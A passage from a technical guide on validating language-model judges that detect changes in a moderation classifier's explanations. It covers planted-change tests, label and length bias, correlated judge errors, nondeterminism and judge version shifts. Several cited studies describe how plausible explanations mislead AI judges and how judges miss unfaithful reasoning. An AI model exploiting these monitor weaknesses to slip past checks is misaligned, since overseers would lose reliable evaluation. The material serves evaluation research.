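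o4-mini caught small edits more often than larger ones. In the single-step test, it found 93% of the edits that changed only a number, 95% of those that changed an operator, such as "add" to "subtract", and 81% of the 37 edits that rewrote a step more extensively but kept its topic. Sentence embeddings have the opposite weakness, since they barely change when one word reverses a sentence's meaning. This is a good reason to use a language model for explanations that share most of their wording, and to test it mainly on pairs in which both the wording and the reason have changed.

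Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and had the judges rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. When 70% of the middle steps were missing, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference score was 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the complete solution and a list of the missing steps. When GPT-4.1 judged the shortened solutions alone, its average was 2.95, so the extra information evidently made the gaps easier to detect. A judge that rates two explanations separately may therefore miss that the new one has dropped a reason. Showing it both explanations should help, and the team can test this by planting omissions.

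### Comparing the judge with simple measures

A judge should find changes that simpler measures miss. *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines* (Russell, 2026) compared people, language models and simple measures on the same 37 bundles of news headlines and snippets, each covering a day of reports about an event. Two people and six language-model set-ups decided whether the reports had begun to present the event differently since the previous bundle, for example as an attack instead of an accident. The reference labels were the two people's decisions after their disagreements had been settled.

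The best language model, GPT-5.5 with only "yes" and "no" as possible answers, had a kappa of 0.55 with the reference. It raised no false alarms but found only 9 of the 17 shifts, a sensitivity of 0.53. The two people had kappas of 0.67 and 0.78 with the reference, but this comparison favours them because their labels were used to make it. Their kappa with each other was 0.57, so GPT-5.5 agreed with the reference about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

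Simple measures separated shifts from non-shifts well. The distance between a bundle's embedding and that of the first bundle about the same event had an AUC of 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A measure that also counted how many key terms had changed since the previous bundle reached 0.91. This does not prove that the measures beat GPT-5.5, since a team would still need to choose a cut-off, and 37 bundles are too few to choose one reliably. But people had seen a shift in at least 87.5% of the cases that the combined measure flagged and a language model did not, compared with at most 25% of the cases that only the language model flagged.

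Embeddings probably did well here because headlines use new words when an accident turns out to be an attack. A templated explanation, however, can give a different reason by changing a single word. How well simple measures work on one kind of explanation is therefore weak evidence of how well they work on another.

The treatment of uncertain answers also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's kappa was −0.24 when it could answer "uncertain" and the analysis counted those answers as "no shift", but 0.14 when it didn't have that option. Removing the option raised GPT-5.5's kappa from 0.25 to 0.55. This is another reason to report "unclear" verdicts separately.

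### Why the results differ

The better results come mainly from judges that compared two texts on a fairly concrete question, such as whether a requirement still has the same number or whether a rationale has become more harmful. In the studies by Namazov and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Han and colleagues, the judges rated one text at a time for qualities such as sufficiency, trustworthiness or faithfulness. Comparing the reasons in two explanations is more like the first task, although deciding whether a reason is really the same can require the kind of inference that the interview judge penalised.

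A judge can also appear to fail because the answer key uses a different criterion. Ahir tested the requirements judge on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first may imply the second, and counted implied sentences as unchanged. By that standard, the judge wrongly answered "changed" on 343 of 700 pairs. Ahir acknowledges that the criteria don't match. "A man is playing the violin" implies "A man is making music" but doesn't mean the same thing, so "changed" is a reasonable answer.

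Disagreement among people limits how well a judge can score, but it does not explain all the poor results. In the quantization study, people agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for written explanations), but the judges still did not match them. In the legal study, only one expert rated the 30 documents, so we cannot tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first any more than the judges did.

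Kappa depends on how common changes are. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 reads the 450 pairs on which two moderation classifiers agree, and the reason has changed in 30 of them. It finds 24 changes and raises 63 false alarms. It is right about 381 pairs, or 85%, but chance alone would produce 77% agreement, so its kappa is about 0.35. In the *DART* sample, where about half the pairs had drifted, nearly the same sensitivity and specificity gave a kappa of 0.65. Teams should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa and not compare kappas from samples with very different shares of changed pairs.

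### A validation recipe

The team starts with its human readers because their verdicts are the standard for everything else. It needs at least two readers, and a third to settle disagreements. The readers use the same definition of a changed reason as the judge and practise on pairs that will not be in the test. In Namazov and colleagues' study, a team of four legal experts worked through 12 pilot decisions in four rounds before settling its guidelines. If the readers still disagree often after practice, the team should improve the definition before looking for faults in the judge.

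The readers then label the test pairs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the version names. The team calculates the readers' agreement before any discussion. It also compares the judge with the settled labels and with each reader, so that it can check the judge's agreement with a reader against the agreement between readers. The ratings in the interview study show why one reader is not enough. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, while the average of three people's ratings reached 0.74 to 0.78. The standard formula for combining raters gives about 0.66 to 0.71 for two people.

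About 200 real pairs is a practical starting point. At a minute per pair, each reader needs a little over three hours. A random sample would contain few changes if the true rate is around 7%, so the team should include all or most of the pairs that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. It then has to correct for the oversampling of flagged pairs in its calculations.

Suppose the judge flagged 36 of the 450 pairs. The readers check all 36 and a random 164 of the other 414. They confirm 27 of the flagged pairs and find 4 changes that the judge missed. The judge therefore caught 27 of the 31 known changes, a sensitivity of 0.87, but this ignores the 250 unflagged pairs that nobody read. Each unflagged pair in the sample represents 414/164, or about 2.5 pairs, so the 4 misses represent about 10. The sensitivity is then 27/37, or 0.73. This estimate is still uncertain, because another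 sample of 164 could easily have contained 1 miss or 10. The true sensitivity could be from about 0.5 to 0.9, which affects how far the team can correct its drift rate, as a later section explains.

Planted changes can narrow that uncertainty for each kind of change. The team takes explanations from comments outside the probe set and edits them. This set of 480 pairs covers the types in the moderation prompt:

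| Kind of pair | Edited version of "The comment insults its readers." | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same reason, similar words | "This comment insults the readers." | 120 |
| Same reason, different words | "The writer calls people names." | 120 |
| Replacement | "The comment threatens its readers." | 60 |
| Narrowing | "The comment insults its readers' intelligence." | 60 |
| Broadening | "The comment insults its readers and tells them to leave." | 60 |
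| Reversal | "The comment defends its readers against an insult." | 60 |

The number of pairs follows from the margin of error that the team will accept. For a detection rate p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 60 pairs and a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 246 pairs of each kind. The 11 entity changes in *IDRAAK* are too few for a reliable estimate, since a judge that normally finds three in four such changes would still find all 11 about 4% of the time. The unchanged pairs should be the largest group because false alarms can easily outnumber real changes. With 240 unchanged pairs and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the margin is just under 4 points.

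Each kind of change should include both light edits and thorough rewrites. If every changed pair had similar wording and every unchanged pair had different wording, a judge could do well or badly by reacting to the wording alone. A language model, preferably a different one from the judge, can draft the edits, but a person has to confirm that each edit changed the reason as intended. If the classifier produces highlights, the set also needs pairs of them, which the team can make by moving the highlight to another phrase in the same comment or to another word that expresses the same idea.

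The team runs the judge once on the finished set, along with a simple measure such as word overlap. If the team changes the judge's prompt afterwards, it needs new test pairs, because it will have adjusted the prompt to the old ones. It should also decide before the run what result would be good enough. A team that uses the judge to choose pairs for people to read can tolerate more false alarms than one that lets the judge block an update automatically.

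The team should report results for each kind of change separately. Suppose there are 60 planted changes of each kind, and the judge finds 58 replacements, 55 reversals, 50 broadenings and 30 narrowings. It has found 80% of the changes overall (193 of 240) but only half of the narrowings. The team could still use it to look for replacements and reversals, while people check a sample of the pairs it marked "same" for missed narrowings. Breaking down the results by form of explanation and by label would also show whether the judge does worse on highlighted words than on sentences, or worse on acceptable comments than on toxic ones.

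## What sways a judge besides the meaning of the explanations

Checking the judge against human readers and planted changes shows how often it is wrong, but some of its mistakes share a cause that affects many pairs. Suppose the new version of the classifier writes longer explanations than the old one, and the judge tends to see a new reason in a longer text. The drift rate will then rise even though no reason has changed. The noise floor does not account for this effect, because retrained copies of the old version write explanations of the usual length. To find such influences, a team has to change one of them while keeping the meaning of the explanations fixed.

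### Reasons that the judge supplies itself

A judge may fill a gap in an explanation with a plausible reason that the classifier didn't use. For example, the new version of the classifier might have learned that comments containing the word "from" tend to be toxic, and highlight only that word in "Go back where you came from, idiots". The judge may treat "from" as standing for the whole hostile phrase and give the reason as hostility towards outsiders. If the old version highlighted the whole phrase, the judge will answer SAME, and the team will miss a change it needed to find. The judge can't check its guess because it has no access to the classifier's calculations.

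That access can matter a great deal. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen3-4B decide whether comments were hate speech. They measured racial bias by swapping words such as "black" and "white" and recording how much the label's probability changed. Then they asked Qwen3 whether each of its 4,000 predictions relied on bias or stereotypes. It answered yes for only 86. The swap changed the probability for those by an average of 0.065 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the flagged predictions were less biased. Importance scores calculated from the model's gradients were much better at identifying biased predictions. The average change was 5.02 points in the half of the predictions where words for a racial group had the highest scores, compared with 0.09 in the other half.

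Qwen3-4B is a small model and was assessing its own predictions. A stronger outside judge might do better, although it would have even less information about what happened inside Qwen3-4B. The importance scores could identify biased predictions within one model but could not reliably identify the fairest of several models, which is a weakness that matters for drift.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5). At least one judge did far better, with an AUC of 0.97, when asked whether changing exactly the facts that the explanation named would get the request approved. But those judges could work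 out the outcome by reading the case, whereas a moderation judge has no comparable way to tell what the classifier would do if "from" were removed, so the team has to run the classifier.

### The pull of a plausible explanation

An explanation can also make a judge less critical of the answer it supports. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 language models an image, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, varying only the explanation attached to it. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had no more effect than the ordinary justification.

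The judges rejected fewer correct answers too, 12.6% with an ordinary justification instead of 23.3% without one. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or only readier to accept, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The average rates above give d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46 without an explanation, and d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84 with one. With an explanation, the judges told right from wrong about as well but accepted many more answers. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra right answers they accepted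 nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

A drift judge could shift in the same way if something in the prompt makes a SAME verdict seem reasonable, such as a claim in the release notes that the update only fixed spelling errors. The judge would miss more changes but raise fewer false alarms, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy might not notice.

Judges differ in how easily explanations sway them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations made Luna more accepting on a separate set of images. Instructing judges to decide conservatively is an uneven remedy. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point, so a team has to test the instruction on the judge it will use.

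*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports that explanations made language models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. A program forecast household electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the importance scores behind each forecast into prose. The same two models then judged whether the forecasts were reliable. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers altered the record of past consumption so that it was too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data and scores, and 15% when they also read an explanation. The explanations described the scores accurately but presented them as sensible and did not mention the strange inputs.

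In another test from the same paper, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved their accuracy. This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' results, where an explanation taken from a different question made judges much more likely to reject even correct answers. Perhaps judges notice more easily when an explanation describes the wrong picture than when it describes the wrong week of electricity use. The electricity study was also small, with 60 test cases and two judge models that are now old.

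People have the same weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. The readers who check a drift judge may therefore fill in the same missing reason as the judge, agree with it, and miss the error.

### Version names, length and tone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept the texts fixed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* to measure the effect of labels alone. For most of their tests, a language model wrote two summaries of a document with the same content in slightly different words. Five small language models then chose the better summary or declared a tie. The models saw the summaries without labels, with one labeled as written by a language model and the other by an older kind of program, with those labels swapped, and with badges that looked credible but meant nothing.

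With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time. With labels, they chose it 75% to 100% of the time, both before and after the labels were swapped, so they cannot simply have preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label. In another breakdown in the paper, the swapped labels moved verdicts in the opposite direction. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the reason is uncertain.

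The judges also gave verdicts under the swapped labels and were then shown the correct ones. With the ordinary prompt, they revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed. Prompting them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first barely lowered the rate, to 76% to 82%. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference lowered it to 5% to 22%. The judge first writes notes on both summaries, with quotations, and cannot edit the notes later. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores decide the verdict. This makes it harder to search for evidence that supports whatever the label suggests.

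As a side effect, the procedure produced ties on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. This complicates the comparison, because a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few verdicts to revise. Two people who checked 100 pairs found 94 and 92 ties, so ties were usually right in this experiment. In a drift check, however, a judge that answered SAME to everything would pass every test for label effects, so the team also has to run planted changes through the same prompt to check that the judge still finds them.

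Length and tone had smaller effects. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards it with the ordinary prompt, 9% to 14% with the list of criteria, and at most 2% with Proof-Before-Preference. A more confident tone had nearly the same effect as padding. A criterion such as completeness may increase the effect of padding by giving the judge a justification for preferring the longer text.

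The judges' explanations changed even when their verdicts did not. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the explanations a judge gave with and without labels. These figures are hard to believe, because the paper's formula is half the cosine distance, and unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5. The distances in the padding test are more plausible, at 0.14 to 0.18 for the ordinary prompt and 0.08 to 0.11 for Proof-Before-Preference. Either way, a judge's stated reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced its verdict.

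The moderation team should therefore remove dates and release notes along with the version names, and nobody should reveal the names later and ask the judge to reconsider. The moderation prompt requires quotations, which is a step towards Proof-Before-Preference. Making separate requests for the two explanations comes closer to that method.

### Mentioning a reason or relying on it

Two judges can both follow their instructions and still measure different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) studied 10,276 cases in which a hint had led a language model to change its answer to a wrong one. Young used three methods to check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the cases. The same list followed by a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet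 4 alone found one in 69.7%.

The gap was largest for hints that invited the model to agree with someone, such as a remark that a professor favoured an answer. The combined method counted 97.3% of these hints as acknowledged, and Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude did. Young explains that the text patterns register any mention of the hint, while Claude's task was to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve with the combined method and seventh with Claude.

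Explanations of toxic comments can be just as ambiguous. "The comment insults its readers, but the main problem is its hostility to foreigners" mentions two reasons but relies mostly on the second. When comparing it with the earlier explanation "The comment insults its readers", one judge might answer BROADER and another REPLACED. If the team counts only replacements as drift, the two judges will produce different drift rates for the same classifier. Combining their verdicts would not settle which rate is right. The team has to decide whether mentioning the original reason is enough to count as keeping it, and write that decision into the prompt.

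### Judges that share their mistakes

Using several judges seems a natural safeguard, but it helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Language models learn from similar data, so two of them may misread the same slang or overlook the same implied insult. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. False verdicts of "contradiction" made up about half of the errors on those items. A panel of drift judges with the same tendency could unanimously report reversals that never happened.

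Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors overlapped even more among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training might explain this, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case clearer instructions might help.

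A judge can also share errors with the model whose work it assesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, they overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family.

Swapping the language models that run a test, including its judges, can change the scores even when the ranking stays almost the same. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchDrift, a tool that rewords test problems and counts how often a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One language model writes the new wordings, a second checks that the correct answer is still the same, and a third marks the answers. When the researchers put other models in these roles, the ranking of the eight tested models by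 fragility barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But the average share of problems on which a right answer became wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The paper describes this shift as within the margins of error, although those margins are only about four points.

An instrument like that may be good enough to find which of several updates changed explanations most, but not to compare 8% with a noise floor of 4% to 7%, unless the same judge produced both figures. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare any of their models with people, so the models might all miss the same things. They also warn that a judge may be more lenient towards answers to reworded problems than to the originals, which would distort the balance between gains and losses. Swapping judges does not rule this out, because the replacement may be lenient in the same way.

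A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce examples, questions and rationales, then judge whether their own output met the original request. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a set of medical errors that clinicians had confirmed. The association held across models but not across topics within a single model, and ten models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a judge's approval of its own earlier work as an independent check.

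### Explanations from the judge's own family

Language models often rate their own writing too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of the judgements, but Qwen still placed them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mainly to the answers themselves. This bias may be stronger for explanations. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured an average bias of 0.25 on tasks that involved writing an explanation and 0.21 on tasks that involved providing information.

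Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025), which separates bias from real differences in quality, found no family bias in Llama and Mistral models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that assess images and text, and found a preference in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, excluding the explanations each judge had written itself made almost no difference to the results.

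A drift judge has less opportunity to favour its own writing because it does not choose a winner. A shared misreading is probably the greater danger. Suppose the team uses the same language model to turn highlighted words into sentences and to judge those sentences. If the model takes "from" to mean hostility towards outsiders when it writes a sentence, the judge will read a clear statement of that reason and will not see the original highlight, which might have led it to doubt the reading. Giving the judge the highlights directly avoids this.

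### Testing for each influence

The team can run the following tests on practice pairs before it fixes the prompt, and once more on fresh pairs afterwards.

| Influence | Test | Remedy | Limits of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap A and B. NARROWER and BROADER should change places, and the other verdicts should stay the same. | Judge each pair in both orders and send disagreements to a person. | It doubles the cost and misses errors that occur in both orders. |
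| Version names | Show the same pairs without names, with the right names and with the names swapped. | Remove names, dates and release notes. | The style of an explanation may still identify the version. |
| Length and tone | Pad one explanation with empty words, or change "insults" to "clearly and undeniably insults". | Ask both versions for explanations of similar length, and require quotations before the verdict. | A length limit can cut out a real reason. |
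| Plausibility | Highlight random, harmless words in toxic comments and count how often the judge names a sensible reason. | Let the judge answer that a highlight gives no clear reason. | Neither the judge nor a person can tell from the text whether an odd word influenced the label. |
| Judge's family | Have judges from two families read explanations from both families. | Use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the explanations. | Models from different families can still share errors. |
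| Shared errors | Count the pairs with settled human labels that all the judges get wrong. | Estimate accuracy from human labels instead of counting votes. | Labels take time, and people can make the same mistake. |

For the first three tests, the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose the team shows the judge 200 pairs, first without names and then with the names "old version" and "new version". Ten verdicts differ, nine from SAME to a change and one the other way. If the names had no effect, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The names have added a net eight changes, or four percentage points, to the drift rate, which is half of the 8% that the team measured for its update.

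The family test needs a judge and a set of explanations from each family, because one family's explanations may be harder to compare. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses such a crossed design. Suppose a judge from family X raises false alarms on 4% of unchanged pairs written by family X and 9% of those written by family Y. If a judge from family Y has rates of 5% on X's pairs and 10% on Y's, both judges do worse on Y's explanations, and there is no sign of family bias. If its rates are instead 9% on X's pairs and 4% on Y's, each judge does better on its own family's writing, and the team should choose a judge from a third family and repeat the test.

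## Whether the same judge, or its replacement, gives the same score again

A team that sends its judge the same 450 pairs twice, with the same prompt and settings, will probably get a few different verdicts. If the provider replaces the model behind the judge between two updates of the classifier, many more could differ. In both cases, the drift rate can change even though the explanations are the same.

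### Asking the same judge twice

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, altered the internal activity of small language models so that they answered questions wrongly, then had GPT-5-mini examine the reasoning the models wrote. The judge decided whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Later it judged a random 200 of the samples again. The table shows its verdicts on false premises:

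| | Second run: false premise | Second run: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: false premise | 151 | 4 | 155 |
| First run: none | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 163 | 37 | 200 |

The two runs agreed on 184 of 200 samples, or 92%. Because both runs found a false premise in most samples, chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.755. The verdict that there was no false premise was rarer and less stable. The second run repeated it for only 33 of 45 samples, compared with 151 of 155 for the verdict that there was one.

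The runs agreed on whether the conclusion followed for 89.5% of the samples. When Cox and colleagues combined the two answers into four types of reasoning, agreement fell to 81.5%. A verdict chosen from the six in the moderation prompt will therefore probably repeat less often than a yes or no. Two samples were labeled "sound" in both runs, which must be a mistake, because valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a wrong answer.

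Raw agreement overstates consistency even more for a drift judge, since most reasons don't change. Suppose the judge marks 36 of the 450 pairs as changed in each of two runs, but only 24 pairs are marked both times. A third of the pairs flagged in the first run are not flagged in the second, yet the runs agree on 426 pairs, or 94.7%. A judge that picked 36 pairs at random each time would reach about 85%, so kappa is 0.64.

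The drift rate is 8% in both runs because as many pairs joined the list of flagged pairs as left it. The two numbers won't always match. If 24 pairs change verdict and each is equally likely to move in either direction, the drift rate will typically differ by about one percentage point between runs. That difference is acceptable in an overall rate, but a person who reads the flagged pairs to find out what changed would get a noticeably different list each time.

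*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast between single verdicts and totals. Judges compared answers in both orders, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Some of the inconsistency comes from the order and some from chance. Yet when two smaller Qwen3 models took the whole test ten times, the share of inconsistent pairs had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. The test contains 9,750 pairs, so chance variation averages out much better than it would over 450.

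An earlier proposal for measuring repeatability came from Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They asked each judge the same question 100 times and calculated McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. If the random errors in different runs are unrelated, it is

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ]

where λᵢ is how strongly run i reflects what all the runs have in common, and θᵢ is the variance of its random error. With λ = 0.8 and θ = 0.36 in every run, omega is 0.64 for one run and 0.90 for five. It describes the combined result of all the runs, so it rises with their number. Over 100 runs, a judge with λ = 0.3 and θ = 0.91 would score 0.91, although any two of its runs would correlate at only 0.09. A team that asks its judge once per pair needs the figure for one run.

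Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also showed that a single comparison between judges can mislead. Agreement among three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 over the 100 repetitions, although half the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469.

### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the highest. The text can still differ between runs because the scores vary slightly. Each score comes from adding many numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

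The order of the additions can change because providers process many users' requests together in a batch. According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identical requests get different answers mainly because batch size varies with the load on the server. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. But if the judge writes "hostility" instead of "insult" at such a point, everything it writes afterwards builds on that word, including the verdict, which the moderation prompt puts last and which can therefore change too.

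Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into this problem while trying to study whether a judge could tell from part of a solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They set standards for the judge before collecting data. The judge failed to meet them in both campaigns they ran, so they never got to their original question.

In the first campaign, the judge estimated the probability of a correct answer for each of four solutions to a problem. When it repeated the task, its estimates typically changed by less than 0.01, but the rankings implied by the two sets of estimates had a median correlation of only 0.40, below the required 0.90. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so their estimates were nearly equal and tiny changes reordered them. In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten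 solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests byte for byte a day later and got the same ranking 78 times, short of the 99 they had required.

A full ranking of ten solutions is unusually easy to change, since swapping any two neighbours counts as a failure. In the same 100 repeats, the top choice stayed the same 95 times, and so did 98.6% of the pairwise orderings. A drift verdict has fewer ways to change, but a pair on the border between SAME and NARROWER is like two nearly tied solutions, so its verdict may flip for no good reason.

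In a follow-up, rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% of the time between days, which gives little sign that the provider had changed the model overnight. Four providers had rates between 74% and 88%. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration that produced it, but it did little to explain the mismatches. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and answers with the same fingerprint matched no more often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time.

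Running the judge on one's own machine makes its scores more repeatable if the machine isn't busy. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. With one request at a time, 1.28% of the repeated rankings differed. With eight other streams of requests in the background, 10.75% differed. They tested one model on one set-up, and they caution that although load can have this effect, their result doesn't show that it explains the variation at commercial providers. A team that hosts its own judge should measure repeatability under the load it expects when processing the real pairs.

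### What repeating the question can fix

Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random variation, but mainly for pairs that were already fairly clear. If the judge returns "changed" 90% of the time for a pair, the majority of three verdicts will be "changed" 97% of the time. If it returns "changed" 60% of the time, the majority will be "changed" only 65% of the time, so a person should read such a pair.

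Repeating a judgment doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B to choose the better of two answers in a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time.

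The team should fix the number of repeats in advance and keep every verdict. Rerunning the judge only when a result looks wrong, or until two runs agree, would bias the measurement toward the desired answer. Starting with a small trial can avoid unnecessary runs. If the judge reads 100 practice pairs three times each, the team can see how many verdicts vary before deciding whether to repeat the judging for all 450 pairs.

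### When a new model replaces the judge

Yang and colleagues found that a newer or larger judge was seldom clearly more accurate than the one before it. They tested four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. On the three datasets that required a choice between two answers, they made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. Only two gains were clearly larger than chance, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, with the 4-billion-parameter model. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. The best judge also differed between datasets.

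Equal accuracy does not make two judges interchangeable, because they can be right about different pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* looks at what changes inside the scores. Over 14,882 requests, old and new versions of several judges scored the same research proposals, and the paper separates three effects that need different responses. The moderation examples in this table assume a judge that grades the difference between two explanations:

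| Effect | What it might look like in moderation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The zero point moves | The new judge gives every pair a slightly higher grade. | Use pairs that both judges have scored to convert old grades into new ones. |
| The ranks change | The new judge is stricter about implied insults and more lenient about narrower reasons. | Rescore the old pairs with the new judge, or keep the old judge. |
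| Resolution disappears | The new judge gives nearly every pair the same grade. | Do not use the new judge for this task. |

Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 mostly shifted the scores by a constant. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation on both test items and ordinary proposals. Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 changed how the proposals ranked. Gemma 4 was stricter with the weakest third of the proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient with the strongest third, by 0.43. No formula that uses only the old score, such as adding a constant, can correct for this, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new scores.

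Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in its predecessor's. The fault was only in the final score, because the model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. A reworded prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model scored code reviews. A team therefore has to test a new judge on the task and prompt the team will use.

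The effects can also occur together. The main effect for Qwen was a shift in the average score, but its rankings of the proposals also changed more between versions than when either version scored them twice. Correcting for the average shift would not remove those ranking changes.

The paper proposes a check of about 200 requests on a few dozen test items before a team adopts a new judge. The team looks first for lost resolution, then for changed ranks, and then for a moved zero point. One warning sign is that more than half of the scores are identical. In a drift check, this sign works only if the test items include many known changes, because even a good judge will answer SAME to over 90% of ordinary pairs.

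The researchers set the thresholds partly from data they had already seen, but fixed them before testing the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter, and the two versions disagreed on 33% of the ordinary proposals, with one version's score passing the cut-off and the other's failing. After recalibration, they still disagreed on 19%.

### The same model name, opposite results

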